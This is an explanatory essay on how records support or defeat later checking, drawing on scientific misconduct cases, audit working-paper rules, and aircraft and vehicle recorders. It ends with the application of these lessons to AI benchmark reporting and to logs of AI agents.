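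His notebooks contain many more. In *Subelectrons, Presuppositions, and the Millikan-Ehrenhaft Dispute* (1978), the historian Gerald Holton counted about 140 runs between October 1911 and April 1912. Millikan had added comments as he worked, such as "Publish this Beautiful one" beside one drop and "Error high will not use" beside another. Holton thought Millikan's belief in a single unit of charge had guided which readings he trusted. Ehrenhaft, who had no such belief, took his odd readings at face value. Millikan turned out to be right, but someone with an equally firm but mistaken belief could have chosen readings the same way.

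Allan Franklin, a physicist and philosopher, counted the drops again in 1981 and found 175. Millikan had measured 68 of them before the date of the first drop he published, probably while he was still getting the apparatus to work. That leaves 107, so he left out 49 from the period he claimed to report in full. When Franklin added usable drops that Millikan had omitted and recalculated the charge, it hardly changed, although the uncertainty grew a little. A few of the omitted drops seemed to have no fault except that their results disagreed with Millikan's value for the charge.

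The physicist David Goodstein pointed out in *In Defense of Robert Andrews Millikan* (2001) that Millikan's paper also describes the 58 drops as those with "complete series of observations", and that Millikan had broken off many of the other runs early. On this reading, "all of the drops" means all of the complete ones. Goodstein is probably right about why Millikan left out most of the others. But a reader in 1913 would surely have taken "not a selected group" to mean that he had left out nothing, so the sentence was misleading even if the result was sound.

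Holton, Franklin and Goodstein could have this argument only because Millikan wrote down the drops he rejected, often with a reason. If he had kept notes on only the 58 drops he published, his claim would have looked true.

### Imanishi-Kari and the green tapes

Thereza Imanishi-Kari's records caused a much longer dispute. In 1986 she, the Nobel laureate David Baltimore and four others published a paper in *Cell* reporting that a foreign antibody gene given to mice changed the antibodies they made from their own genes. Margot O'Toole, a junior researcher in Imanishi-Kari's laboratory, found 17 notebook pages that seemed to conflict with the paper. Scientists at two universities and a government panel reviewed the paper and found errors but no misconduct.

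A congressional subcommittee then asked the Secret Service, whose document examiners were used to checking currency and birth certificates, to examine the notebooks. In 1994 the Office of Research Integrity (ORI), which oversees misconduct cases in federally funded health research, concluded that Imanishi-Kari had fabricated data and joined in proposing to bar her from federal grants for ten years. She appealed, and the HHS Departmental Appeals Board's decision, *Thereza Imanishi-Kari, Ph.D., DAB No. 1582* (1996), sets out the evidence in detail.

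Much of that evidence concerned paper tape. Machines measured radioactivity in samples and printed the counts on strips, which researchers cut and pasted onto notebook pages. Some of Imanishi-Kari's strips dated 1985 were greenish, but the examiners found no green tape dated after January 1984 in other researchers' notebooks. Her green strips also matched much older ones in type and ink. The examiners also compared paper, ink and the impressions that handwriting leaves on the sheet below. They concluded that she had written some of the pages dated 1984 two years later, in 1986, and ORI argued that she did so after the paper came out.

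The board found that the examiners had wrongly assumed the notebook was a contemporaneous record in date order. Imanishi-Kari had usually scribbled a few details on each tape, often without a date, and left it in a folder or a loose pile. She pasted tapes onto pages when she needed them for a paper or could no longer stand the mess, sometimes long afterwards, and many of her dates were estimates. Baltimore testified that some printouts were yellowing on her window sill, but that she could find a result as fast as if she had a notebook in front of her. She put the pages together as a notebook only in 1988, after Congress had demanded her data and a lawyer advised her to organise it. So even if she wrote a page in 1986, the data on it could have come from 1984.

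The argument about green tape also had gaps. To show that nobody used it in 1985, the examiners needed nearly all of that year's tapes. They had about 60 notebooks, but researchers took their notebooks with them when they left, and many of them threw tapes away after copying out the numbers. Staff put part-used rolls back on the machines. They also swapped broken printers without keeping a record, so matching type did not prove that two tapes came from the same printer.

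The examiners also could not say what a normal notebook looked like. Those they collected ranged from bound volumes to folders of loose paper. The Secret Service's own records were patchy. One examiner said he sometimes relied on his own "cryptic" notes, and many of the plates from the ink tests had broken or faded, but he repeated the most important tests and got the same results. Imanishi-Kari had long offered to let doubters repeat her experiments in her laboratory, but as far as the board knew, nobody had accepted.

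The board also doubted that she had a motive, because most of the disputed data never appeared in the paper and some of it was so strange that it could only have raised questions. The board cleared her of all 19 counts (*Imanishi-Kari's Appeal*, Ehrlich's letter criticising the decision, takes that number from a news report). It did not claim to know everything that had happened, and said that no hearing could entirely rule out improper action. But ORI had failed to show that fabrication was more likely than not, which was the standard it had to meet.

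The board's criticism of the forensic evidence is persuasive, but it also means that her untidy records made the accusation almost impossible to prove or disprove. If she had kept a bound notebook and dated each page as she wrote it, proof that a 1984 page came from 1986 would have been very damaging, while passing the same tests might have spared her most of a ten-year dispute.

### Schön's deleted files

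Jan Hendrik Schön, a physicist at Bell Labs in New Jersey, published a series of striking results on electronic devices made from organic materials. In 2002 other physicists noticed that graphs from supposedly different experiments had identical random noise. Bell Labs appointed a committee led by Malcolm Beasley of Stanford University, and the committee reported that September.

The committee asked for his records and found that he had not kept proper laboratory notebooks. He had deleted almost all his raw data files, reportedly because his computer lacked space. None of the working devices survived either, because he had damaged them or thrown them away, or they had been damaged in transit. He had made nearly all the measurements alone, and no co-author had witnessed any of the most important results.

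With so little to examine, the committee relied on the published graphs and the processed data that remained. It found that Schön had used the same data for different experiments and that some curves came from mathematical formulas instead of measurements. It upheld 16 of 24 allegations and cleared his co-authors of misconduct. Schön admitted to mistakes but said he had seen the effects he reported.

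He was caught despite deleting the files because he had carelessly published the same noise more than once. If he had generated new noise for every graph, the committee would have had a much harder job. A colleague who had asked to watch one key measurement, or to see its raw data, might have exposed him years earlier.

### What editors find when they ask for raw data

Journal editors can ask for raw data before they publish, although most have traditionally taken authors on trust. In *No raw data, no science*, Miyakawa (2020) reported that he had handled 180 manuscripts as editor of *Molecular Brain* since 2017, and had requested raw data for 41 of them before sending them to reviewers. Authors withdrew 21 of the 41. He rejected 19 of the remaining 20 because the data were insufficient, and accepted one. In seven of the rejected manuscripts, the data did not match the results.

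Fourteen of the 40 failed manuscripts later appeared in other journals, 12 of them in journals whose policies required or recommended that authors share data on request. Miyakawa wrote to those 12 sets of authors as a reader to ask for their data. Ten didn't reply and one refused. The last sent data for one sample per condition when there should have been six.

Miyakawa asked for raw data only when results looked "too beautiful to be true", so the 41 papers were the most suspicious ones rather than a typical sample. Even so, the figures don't show that 40 of them lacked real data. Some authors may have preferred a less demanding journal, and some may not have wanted to provide the extra statistics he also asked for. He suspects that some of the data never existed, but he could not check. The seven mismatches are stronger evidence of a problem, though some could be honest mistakes.

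Medical trials offer a better comparison of papers with and without raw records. In *False individual patient data and zombie randomised controlled trials submitted to Anaesthesia*, Carlisle (2020) assessed 526 trials submitted to the journal between February 2017 and March 2020. He had a spreadsheet of each patient's measurements for 153 of them. He found false data in 67 of those 153 trials (44%), but in only 6 of the 373 trials without a spreadsheet (2%). He classed 40 of the 153 as "zombies", meaning that their false data were bad enough to ruin the whole trial, compared with 3 of the 373.

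Faked data are easier to spot in a spreadsheet than in averages alone, because a forger has to invent thousands of plausible numbers instead of a few. Carlisle looked for repeated sequences, impossible values and suspicious patterns in the final digits. In one spreadsheet with 536 rows, copied blocks of patients became obvious only when he sorted them by age, height and weight. The journal had already published that trial by the time he found them. The researchers who ran another trial told the journal that an uncredited medical student had made the data up.

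The gap between 44% and 2% exaggerates the effect, because the two groups of trials differed from the start. Until early 2019 the journal asked for spreadsheets only when something looked wrong. After that it routinely requested them from authors in seven countries that submitted many papers, including China, Egypt and Japan. Comparing all the trials before and after the change avoids the bias from how the journal picked individual trials. Carlisle found false data in 4% of all trials in the earlier period and 29% in the later one, when about two-thirds came with spreadsheets. He may have become better at spotting problems, but that probably doesn't explain most of such a large rise.

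Carlisle made the judgements himself, and he acknowledges he might have been biased against submissions from some countries. His "false" category includes wrong calculations as well as fabrication, so 44% is not a fraud rate. He also found some false data only on a second or third look. Even so, his results are good evidence that editors who see only a paper's summary figures miss a lot of false data.

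### When the records are missing

Journals can reject a paper if its authors won't provide data, but misconduct investigators have to decide whether missing records count against the scientist. The US Public Health Service, which funds most federal medical research, adopted a broad rule in 2005, reprinted in HHS's *Public Health Service Policies on Research Misconduct* (2022). Under it, missing records were evidence of misconduct if the scientist had intentionally, knowingly or recklessly destroyed them, failed to keep them when she could have, or failed to produce them in time. Investigators also had to show that her conduct departed significantly from accepted practice in her field.

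The government rewrote the rule in 2024. HHS's *Public Health Service Policies on Research Misconduct* (2024) explains that it first proposed to drop the section on evidence because other parts of the rule covered the subject, but restored it after objections. The restored version is narrower. According to eCFR's *Title 42*, a continuously updated online version of the regulations, destroying records is evidence of misconduct if the scientist did it intentionally or knowingly after learning of the allegations. Refusing to hand over records she claims to have is also evidence. The new rule applies to allegations institutions receive on or after January 1, 2026.

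This gives scientists a strong reason not to delete anything once they know about an accusation, but a weaker reason to keep good records before then. Under the old wording, if a scientist recklessly kept no records, their absence could be used against her. The new wording doesn't mention that situation, or files deleted before anyone complained. If the rule had applied to Schön, whose work was outside its scope, his deletions would have counted against him automatically only if he made them after he knew of the allegations. Someone who plans to invent data may now be better off keeping no records than keeping some that could contradict him.

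He would still be taking a risk, because HHS says investigators may draw an adverse inference in other circumstances where appropriate. The narrower wording may also protect scientists who lose records innocently, as happens when they move laboratories or change computers. Accusations can arrive years later. The old rule excused ordinary losses, but a scientist with a messy office might have struggled to persuade investigators that hers was one.

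Good notebooks can also help honest scientists defend themselves against accusations of misconduct. Investigators must give due consideration to credible evidence that a mistake was honest. A dated entry from before the accusation, with the original figure still legible under the correction, is likely to persuade them more than anything the scientist says afterwards.

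## Auditors' working papers and how much documentation is enough

An entry can follow most of the notebook rules and still give as little information as the slip that read "Jacobs, 35 hours". Nobody can write down everything, so a standard has to define how much is enough. The American rules for auditors do this by describing the reader the documentation is for.

An auditor is an outside accountant who examines a company's accounts and gives an opinion on whether they are fairly stated. Investors see the opinion but not the working papers, the auditor's record of what she checked and found. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets the rules for audits of American public companies and inspects the firms that carry them out.

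### The experienced-auditor test

*AS 1215*, the PCAOB's standard on audit documentation, requires working papers to contain enough information for an experienced auditor with no previous connection to the audit to understand the work. The PCAOB adapted this test from a US General Accounting Office standard for government audits.

An "experienced" reader understands auditing and has studied the company's industry and its accounting problems, so the papers for a bank's audit don't have to explain what a loan is. But she had no part in the audit and can't fill gaps from memory. A note such as "same issue as last year, see Tom" might be enough for a colleague but would be useless to her.

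A reader of the working papers must be able to understand the nature, timing, extent and results of each procedure. If an auditor tested sales, the nature of the test is whether he matched invoices to delivery records or only asked the sales manager about them. Timing matters because a stock count in October is weaker evidence about the stock on December 31. The extent could be 30 invoices or 3,000, and the results include any that didn't match. The reader must also be able to see what evidence the auditor obtained, what he concluded from it, who did the work, who reviewed it, and the dates of both.

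Auditors don't have to copy every invoice they inspect, as long as they identify which ones they looked at. The standard gives the example of a sample that starts at invoice 452 and takes every 40th one after it. From that description, an outsider can work out that the next two were 492 and 532, and ask the company for them. This works only while the company still has the invoices. For important contracts, auditors have to keep a copy or a summary.

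How much an auditor writes depends on the risk of error and on how much judgement the work took. A bank's estimate of how many of its loans will go bad needs a much fuller explanation than the balance of its cash account.

Auditors must also keep any information they find that contradicts their final conclusion on a significant issue, along with records of how the team settled its disagreements. Without this rule, they could make a wrong conclusion look convincing by leaving out the evidence against it. The rule does little about auditors who avoid looking for such evidence, because they will have none to record.

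If someone later finds that the working papers don't record a piece of work, the auditor needs other persuasive evidence that it was done. The auditor's spoken explanation can clarify other written evidence but isn't enough alone. This rule is hard on an auditor who did the work and forgot to write it down, but an inspector can't distinguish that auditor from one who never did the work.

### When the file closes

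An audit firm that releases its report on March 1 must have finished all the testing and the supervisors' reviews by then. It has until March 15 to assemble the final file, which it must keep for seven years from the release date. Once the file closes, the firm may add papers but not remove any, and each addition must show the date, who prepared it and why it was added. A mistaken paper stays in the file beside its correction, much as a crossed-out figure stays legible in a lab notebook.

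Until recently the firm would have had 45 days, or until April 15, but the PCAOB (2024) cut the period to 14 days. For firms that audit more than 100 public companies, the new deadline applies to financial years beginning on or after December 15, 2024, and for smaller firms it applies a year later. Many smaller firms will first have to comply in early 2027, when they finish auditing 2026 accounts. According to CFO Dive, the PCAOB wanted to start inspections sooner and to "reduce the window of opportunity for improper alteration of audit documentation".

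### Arthur Andersen and what came after

Arthur Andersen, then one of the world's five largest accounting firms, audited Enron, a Houston energy company that collapsed in December 2001 after hiding debts and inflating its profits. The US Supreme Court's decision in *Arthur Andersen LLP v. United States* (2005) describes how the firm handled its audit papers. Andersen's policy was to keep one central file for each audit, containing only what was relevant to supporting its work. In October 2001, as Enron's troubles grew, a partner told a training meeting that if staff destroyed documents under the policy and someone sued the next day, anything that might have been of interest would be "gone and irretrievable".

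A week later the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) began asking Enron questions. Andersen knew about the inquiry by October 19. On October 23 the partner in charge of the Enron audit told his team to follow the document policy, and they shredded paper and deleted files until the SEC subpoenaed the firm in November.

A jury convicted Andersen in June 2002 of obstructing the SEC. The Supreme Court overturned the verdict three years later because the judge's instructions had allowed jurors to convict without finding that the firm knew it was doing wrong. By then Andersen had lost its clients and nearly all its staff. The justices also noted that managers may ordinarily tell staff to follow a valid policy on discarding documents.

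Prosecutors had relied on a law against corruptly persuading other people to destroy documents, which did not clearly cover someone who shredded her own. Congress closed this gap in July 2002 with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which made it a crime, with up to 20 years in prison, to destroy, alter or falsify a record in order to obstruct a federal investigation, even one that has not yet begun. The act also made it a crime for auditors of public companies to knowingly and wilfully fail to keep their papers for five years. In the same act, Congress created the PCAOB and told it to require seven years. Under the PCAOB's rules, a firm can no longer keep only the papers that support its opinion.

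The new law didn't end tampering. In 2016 senior people at KPMG, another of the largest firms, obtained a confidential PCAOB list of the KPMG audits due for inspection. KPMG had already issued its opinions, but the 45-day periods for closing the files had not run out. The partners had staff secretly review the listed audits again and improve the papers before the inspectors arrived. The scheme came to light after a colleague reported a similar leak the next year. In 2019 KPMG admitted the facts and paid the SEC a $50 million penalty, which also covered cheating by its auditors on training exams.

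The ban on removing papers did not yet apply to those files, because it starts only when a file closes. With a 14-day deadline, most of them would probably have closed before the list arrived.

### What the inspection figures measure

PCAOB inspectors pick parts of an audit, read the working papers and question the team. Their most widely quoted figure is the Part I.A deficiency rate, the share of inspected audits in which the firm issued its opinion without enough suitable evidence. The rate for all inspected firms fell from 46% in 2023 (Thomson Reuters, *Preliminary inspection results show improvement for large audit firms this year*) to 38% in 2024 and 23% in 2025 (Jha, 2026, *PCAOB report shows continued audit quality improvement in 2025*). The rate for the Big Four (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC) fell from 20% to 8% in 2025, while the rate for firms outside the United States that don't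 belong to a global network was 58%.

*Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* (Ho and Flook, 2026) explains that inspectors choose most audits for their risk, so these figures aren't estimates for audits in general. An auditor can also gather too little evidence about accounts that are right, so a deficiency doesn't mean that the company's accounts were wrong. *PCAOB Inspection Reports* (2026), from the Center for Audit Quality, which represents the audit profession, cautions that inspection findings aren't meant as a comprehensive assessment of a firm. Because auditors can't rely on spoken explanations alone, some deficiencies may reflect good work that nobody wrote down.

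George Kramer, who spent 12 years in the PCAOB's legal office, doubts that the Big Four's audits improved as much as their inspection results suggest. In *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026), he puts the odds of such a fall in deficiency rates happening by chance at 1 in 14,000. EY's rate fell from 28% to 5%, which the firm credits to a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. Kramer suspects that the regulator has become more lenient. Firms can ask the board to change draft findings, but he admits that he is speculating because the process is confidential.

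He has reason to be suspicious. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have abolished the PCAOB, although the Senate removed that part. The SEC (2026), which oversees the PCAOB, then cut the board's 2026 budget by 9.4% to $362.1 million. It also replaced all but one of the board's members. The new chairman, Demetrios Logothetis, had spent 40 years at EY, according to the SEC's announcement.

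But the PCAOB's previous acting chair had already reported better preliminary results for the largest firms before the new board arrived. The rate also fell from 52% to 18% at American firms that have many public clients but belong to no global network. Favouritism towards the Big Four therefore probably doesn't explain the whole improvement. More lenient inspections of all firms, better audits or a less risky selection of audits to inspect might explain it. Outsiders can't tell which, because they don't see the working papers or the draft findings.

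### Checking the work or checking the paperwork

Michael Power, an accounting professor at the London School of Economics, made a broader objection in *The Audit Society* (1997). Auditors usually can't watch the activity they are judging, so they examine an organisation's internal controls and the documents those controls produce. Managers learn what auditors look for and focus on producing it, sometimes neglecting the real work. Audits are also hard to judge, because a thorough one and a superficial one can both end in a clean report. People usually respond to scandals by demanding more auditing. Power thought this could turn auditing in hospitals and universities, as well as companies, into a ritual that comforts people without telling them much.

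The PCAOB's current plans make his objection more pressing. On November 2, 2026, the SEC approved amendments to the board's standard on audit firms' quality control, which takes effect on December 15 (Bramwell, *SEC Approval of QC 1000 Amendments a 'Significant Milestone for the PCAOB'*, 2026). Logothetis wants inspectors to focus less on individual files and more on firms' quality control systems (Vien, *PCAOB approves modernized inspections*). That would put inspectors one step further from the accounts. However, Logothetis has said that using firms' own assessments to find risky audits could let the PCAOB inspect more of them (Bloomberg Law, *US Audit Board Chair Pledges to Modernize Inspections Program*, 2026).

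The best reply to Power is that auditors can redo some of the work. They can recount the stock, recalculate the interest or match the same invoices to the delivery records, and an inspector can repeat a sample of their tests. If 5% of a company's invoices are wrong, a random sample of 60 has about a 95% chance of including at least one. If only 1% are wrong, the chance drops to about 45%. Re-performing a sample is therefore a good way to find common errors, but it can easily miss a single large fraud.

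A check also works only if its evidence comes from somewhere the company doesn't control. Wirecard, a German payments company, collapsed in June 2020 after it admitted that €1.9 billion in its accounts probably didn't exist. The Financial Times reported that for several years its auditor, EY, had relied on documents and screenshots from Wirecard and a trustee instead of asking the Singapore bank that supposedly held much of the money. An inspector who repeated EY's check on the same documents would have been reassured too, but a letter to the bank could have exposed the problem. Power's objection holds for checks that use only the documents on file. Those checks are cheaper, so auditors and inspectors will always be tempted to do nothing more.

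### Applying the test to an AI score

Suppose an AI company reports that its new model scored 72% on a test of 500 programming tasks. Could an experienced tester who had no part in the work judge that claim?

An outsider checking a company's test of an AI model would first need to know which version of the test the company used, what tools the model had, and whether a program or another model graded the answers. She would also need the date and the exact version of the model, because companies sometimes update a model without changing its name.

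The number of attempts can change the score a great deal. A score of 72% is a weaker result if the model had three tries at each task and needed only one success than if it had a single try. Excluding tasks can also change the score. Here, 72% means that the model solved 360 of the 500 tasks. If the company had started with 560 and dropped 60 because the software crashed, counting those as failures would lower the score to 64%. Either method might be reasonable, but the reader has to know which one the company chose.

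She would also want the evidence against the claim, such as an earlier run with a lower score or an engineer's worry that the model had seen some of the tasks in training. She would need to know who ran the test, who reviewed it, whether they worked for the company, and what the company concluded from it. With 500 tasks, chance alone could move the score by about four points either way, so 72% would be weak evidence that the model was better than one that scored 70%.

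If the company had kept the agent logs, the reviewer could pick 60 tasks at random and regrade the answers without rerunning the model. She might still disagree with the company about what counts as a fair test. Auditors can leave a lot out of their working papers because they share professional exams and long-established methods. AI testers have much less in common, so the company should also explain choices that might seem obvious to its own staff, such as why it stopped the model after 40 steps instead of 100.

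## Flight and vehicle recorders

Aircraft recorders depend much less on people's memory or goodwill than an auditor's working papers do. Engineers decide years in advance what a recorder will store, and it starts when the aircraft powers up. An auditor decides what goes into the working papers, and an inspector can't check a test the auditor forgot to write down.

Most airliners carry a flight data recorder, which stores measurements, and a cockpit voice recorder, which stores speech and other sounds. American rules list 88 measurements that newer airliners must record, and set a range, an accuracy and a sampling rate for each. Vertical acceleration, for example, must be recorded eight times a second. The memory sits in a case designed to survive an impact of 3,400 times the force of gravity, an hour in a fire at 1,100°C and a month under the sea. When the memory is full, new data overwrite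 the oldest.

### David Warren's wire recorder

In the early 1950s several Comets, the first jet airliners, crashed for reasons nobody understood. David Warren, a scientist at a government aeronautical laboratory in Melbourne, had seen a miniature recorder called the Minifon at a trade fair. He realised that a cockpit recorder could preserve the crew's speech up to the moment of a crash, according to Defence Science and Technology Group's *Black box flight recorder*, which dates the idea to 1953 and the demonstration model to 1957. The prototype recorded on a continuous loop, so nobody had to change the reel. Museums Victoria's *The Black Box Flight Recorder* reports that it held four hours of speech as well as instrument readings.

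Schofield (2014), who worked with Warren, recalls widespread resistance to the invention. Australia's pilots' federation called it "a snooping device", the NZ Herald reports, but British aviation officials were enthusiastic. After an accident in Queensland in 1960, Australia became the first country to make black boxes compulsory, according to Guinness World Records' *First black box aircraft data recorder*. But the United States had already required some airliners to carry a simpler device that scratched a few readings onto metal foil.

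### Alaska Airlines flight 1282 and the two-hour loop

American voice recorders held only 30 minutes of audio when they came into use in 1966, and later ones held two hours. That is usually enough for a crash, which cuts the power and stops the recorder with the last two hours intact. But if the aircraft lands safely, the recorder keeps running and gradually records over the audio of the emergency.

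On January 5, 2024, a panel covering an unused door opening blew out of an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737 at about 14,800 feet. The pilots landed safely in Portland, Oregon. The airline's manual told them to cut power to the voice recorder by pulling its circuit breaker, if possible, but they didn't. Jennifer Homendy, who chairs the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), said that maintenance staff went out to pull the breaker "right at about the two-hour mark", as quoted in Cyprus Mail's *No data captured on Alaska Airlines 737 cockpit voice recorder* (2024). By then the recorder had erased its audio of the flight.

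NTSB's *In-Flight Separation of Left Mid Exit Door Plug, Alaska Airlines Flight 1282* (2025) still found that the panel came off because Boeing workers had opened it in the factory and closed it without the four bolts that held it in place. But the captain and a flight attendant had also repeatedly failed to reach each other over the interphone. Without the recording, the NTSB couldn't tell whether anything besides the noise had caused this, so it didn't know whether to recommend better equipment, procedures or training.

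The factory records also had a gap. Boeing's rules required staff to create a removal record when they opened the panel, which would have prompted an inspection after they closed it. Nobody created one, and none of the workers on duty said they knew who had opened the panel. This kind of record fails if one person forgets to create it. The voice recorder captured the flight automatically, but a person had to stop it from erasing the sound.

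The NTSB lists 22 investigations since October 2018, including this one, that were hampered because recorders had overwritten the cockpit audio. Ten of them concerned runway incursions, in which an aircraft or vehicle is on a runway when it shouldn't be. Investigating these near misses can reveal a danger before it kills anyone, but the aircraft often keep flying, and their recorders record over the incident. In 2017 an Air Canada jet in San Francisco lined up to land on a taxiway and flew over two aircraft waiting there. Its recorder had overwritten the audio of the approach before the airline learned how serious the incident was.

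In *Extended Duration Cockpit Voice Recorders* (2018), the NTSB recommended 25 hours of sound, about as long as flight data recorders already had to cover. Europe has required this on large new aircraft since 2021. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) adopted the requirement for new aircraft in February 2026. According to the FAA's *25-Hour Cockpit Voice Recorder (CVR) Requirement, New Aircraft Production* (2026), the longer recorder adds at most about $5,200 to the price of a new aircraft. Replacing the recorders in some 23,000 existing aircraft would cost roughly $580 million for equipment alone. The FAA's rule does not require that replacement, but Congress has separately told airlines to refit their existing aircraft by May 2030.

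A 25-hour recording would have been more than enough for flight 1282. It may not be enough if a crew doesn't report an incident for several days, so the NTSB also wants airlines to make both ground staff and pilots responsible for saving the recording.

### Jeju Air flight 2216 and the missing minutes

On December 29, 2024, a Jeju Air Boeing 737 hit a flock of ducks while approaching Muan in South Korea. It landed on its belly, ran off the runway and struck a concrete embankment, killing 179 of the 181 people on board. Good Morning America reported from the preliminary findings that both recorders stopped at 08:58:50, so they are missing the last four minutes and seven seconds before the aircraft hit the embankment at 09:02:57.

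The aircraft probably lost all electrical power. AVweb's *Last Four Minutes Of CVR, FDR Data Missing From Jeju Crash* reports that it stopped broadcasting its position at the same time. South Korean investigators examined the voice recorder first and sent it to the NTSB when they found the gap, according to TRT World's *South Korean crashed jet's black boxes stop recording before impact*. Without the NTSB's confirmation, an outsider might suspect that someone had removed the missing minutes.

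A small battery could have kept the voice recorder running. The Korea Times (2025) cites media reports that the aircraft lacked an independent power supply for its recorder, which would have provided more than nine minutes of power. The United States has required one on new airliners since April 2010, but this aircraft dated from 2009. Such a battery powers only the voice recorder and its microphone, so the flight data would probably still have been lost.

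The surviving data covers the first part of the emergency. Sing Tao Headline's *济州航空空难* (2026) describes interim findings released by a lawmaker's office. According to those findings, the first officer shouted "Bird" at about 08:58:11. The crew called for a go-around nine seconds later, and the recorder picked up the sound of the collision six seconds after that. The crew then shut down the left engine, while the right one ran until impact.

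The recorders can't show what the pilots said or did next, including whether they tried to lower the wheels. But investigators didn't need the recorders to study the embankment. Their simulation suggested that without the embankment, the aircraft would have slid about 770 metres and stopped, and everyone might have lived.

### Air India flight 171 and two lines of speech

Air India flight 171 crashed seconds after taking off from Ahmedabad on June 12, 2025, killing 260 people. The recorders worked, but people still disagree about what happened. India's Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau (AAIB) said in its preliminary report that the fuel switches for both engines had moved from "run" to "cutoff". One pilot asked the other why he had cut off the fuel, and the other said he hadn't. NDTV Profit's *Air India Crash Probe Nears End, Centre Tells Supreme Court* (2026) recounts that the report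 didn't quote their exact words or identify who asked.

Captain Sumeet Sabharwal's father alleges that officials visited his home and implied that his son had cut the fuel. He has asked India's Supreme Court for an independent investigation. The flight data can show that a switch changed position, but not who moved it. The NTSB has long recommended cockpit cameras to help answer such questions, but pilots' unions have opposed them.

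In July 2026 the government told Parliament that investigators had found no abnormality in the fuel switches' locking mechanism and that the manufacturer's facility in Seattle was examining the complete thrust control module (IANS, *Air India Crash* (2026)). This makes it less likely that a faulty lock let the switches slip, but it doesn't show who or what moved them. In a court filing that month, the AAIB said it had transcribed the cockpit conversation and carried out a psychological autopsy, but it didn't say whose (CNA, *Air India crash probe enters final stages after cockpit recorder, psychology reviews* (2026)).

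The Federation of Indian Pilots suspects that investigators have paid too little attention to the aircraft's electrical system. According to the preliminary report, an emergency turbine was supplying hydraulic power about four seconds after the fuel was interrupted, but the federation says this took 18 seconds in simulator tests (Mint's *Air India AI 171 crash*). If the simulator timing is accurate, the turbine may have deployed before the fuel stopped, which would point to an earlier electrical failure. The timing could also be inaccurate, and outsiders can't determine this without the full flight data. The government told the Supreme Court on November 18, 2026 that the investigation was nearly complete, but Eastern Eye's *Pilots' body says Air India crash jet suffered electrical failure in 2022* (2026) reported on December 1 that the final report still had no date.

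### Why investigators keep cockpit recordings private

The AAIB has refused to release the recording, citing an "absolute statutory prohibition" in Indian rules, according to The Pioneer's *Draft final probe report in Ahmedabad plane crash to be ready* (2026). The international rules are less strict. Under Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the treaty that governs civil aviation, investigations exist to prevent accidents, not to apportion blame. Countries may not release cockpit recordings or witness statements for purposes other than accident investigation unless a designated authority decides that the benefit outweighs the likely harm to the current investigation and future ones.

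In 2015 a vintage jet crashed onto a road during the Shoreham air show in England, killing 11 people. Police wanted material from the accident investigators. In 2016 the High Court gave them film from cockpit cameras that the pilot had used for private purposes, but refused them the statements he had made to investigators. The judges feared that people would stop speaking openly to investigators if the police could later use their answers.

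Cockpit recorders also capture pilots' conversations at work. When the FAA proposed 25-hour recorders, 37 of the 114 comments raised privacy concerns. Some pilots and unions feared that employers would misinterpret conversations and that crews would censor themselves. The FAA replied that its rules forbid it to use the recordings to fine pilots or act against their licences, but it admitted that it has no control over what an airline does with a recording it holds.

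The restriction probably encourages candour, and it has made pilots more willing to accept recorders. How much candour it adds is hard to measure because no comparable group of airlines makes its recordings public. The protection can also fail, as it did when the Jeju crew's words were released early, and it does not stop criminal investigations. South Korean police have booked 45 people on negligence charges over the Jeju crash and hold more than 10,000 pages of material, including a bird study the accident board commissioned, according to Park (2026), in *Bird study in wake of Jeju Air crash*.

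People like Sabharwal's father have to rely on the AAIB's paraphrase. Other governments provide some check, because Annex 13 lets the countries where the aircraft was designed and built take part in the investigation, but those countries may want to protect their manufacturers. Under American law, the NTSB publishes the relevant parts of the conversation in writing and keeps the sound private, which is a reasonable compromise. Bereaved families can then read the actual words, although they still can't check who said them.

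### Crash data in cars

Most new cars have an event data recorder, usually inside the computer that controls the airbags. It continually overwrites a few seconds of data and saves the latest when it detects a crash. American rules have required any recorder fitted to a car to store five seconds of speed, braking and other readings from before the impact. In December 2024 the US road safety regulator issued a rule extending this to 20 seconds, with ten readings a second instead of two. A recorder triggered only by a hard impact can still miss a collision with a pedestrian, because the collision may hardly slow the car.

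Readings from a vehicle recorder can show that a car didn't brake, but not necessarily whether a person or the software was driving. UN Regulation 157, which covers cars that can drive themselves in a motorway lane, therefore requires a separate data storage system. It records when the automation switched on or off and why, when it asked the driver to take over, and when it began an emergency manoeuvre. The system must hold at least 2,500 timestamped entries, which the regulation treats as about six months of use, before it overwrites the oldest. It doesn't have to keep camera images, so its records might prove that the software was driving without showing why the software failed to stop the car.

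*Benavides v. Tesla* involved data that went far beyond these lists. In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla in Key Largo, Florida, with its Autopilot driver assistance on, when he dropped his phone and reached for it. The car ran through a junction and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside it, and badly injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

The Washington Post reported in August 2025 that the car had sent Tesla a file of crash data within minutes of the crash and then deleted its own copy. When the police and later the plaintiffs asked for the data, Tesla said it didn't have it. An expert working for the plaintiffs eventually recovered data from the car's computer showing that the upload had reached Tesla's servers. Tesla's lawyers told the jury that the company had handled the matter clumsily but hadn't hidden anything.

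The jurors found Tesla one-third responsible and ordered it to pay about $243 million, mostly in punitive damages. Tesla said it would appeal. The verdict concerned the car's design and Tesla's warnings, so it didn't settle whether the company had concealed the file.

The recording equipment had worked, but the outsiders who needed the data depended on the company they were suing. American rules partly avoid this problem for event data recorders by requiring manufacturers to ensure that a tool for reading them is commercially available. No such rule covered the much richer file on Tesla's servers. Laws on automated driving should therefore specify who can obtain crash data and how quickly, as well as what the car must store.

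### The ethical black box

In *The Case for an Ethical Black Box* (2017), the roboticist Alan Winfield and the computer scientist Marina Jirotka proposed that robots and autonomous systems carry an equivalent of a flight recorder. It would continuously store what a robot's sensors detected and relevant information about its internal state. If a care robot knocked someone over, an investigator could check whether it had detected the person and what it had decided to do. Winfield and Jirotka argued that without such a record it would be very hard to establish why an accident happened or who was responsible. The comparison between flight recorders and records of AI systems comes mainly from their proposal.

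Much of this also applies to AI agents. The software around an agent can write the log automatically, so it doesn't depend on the agent's own account. The software should save each step as it happens, ideally on another machine, because the most important part could otherwise be lost in a crash, as it was in the power failure on the Jeju flight. A company that deletes logs after 30 days will lose the evidence of any harm people notice later, just as a recorder on a two-hour loop overwrites anything older.

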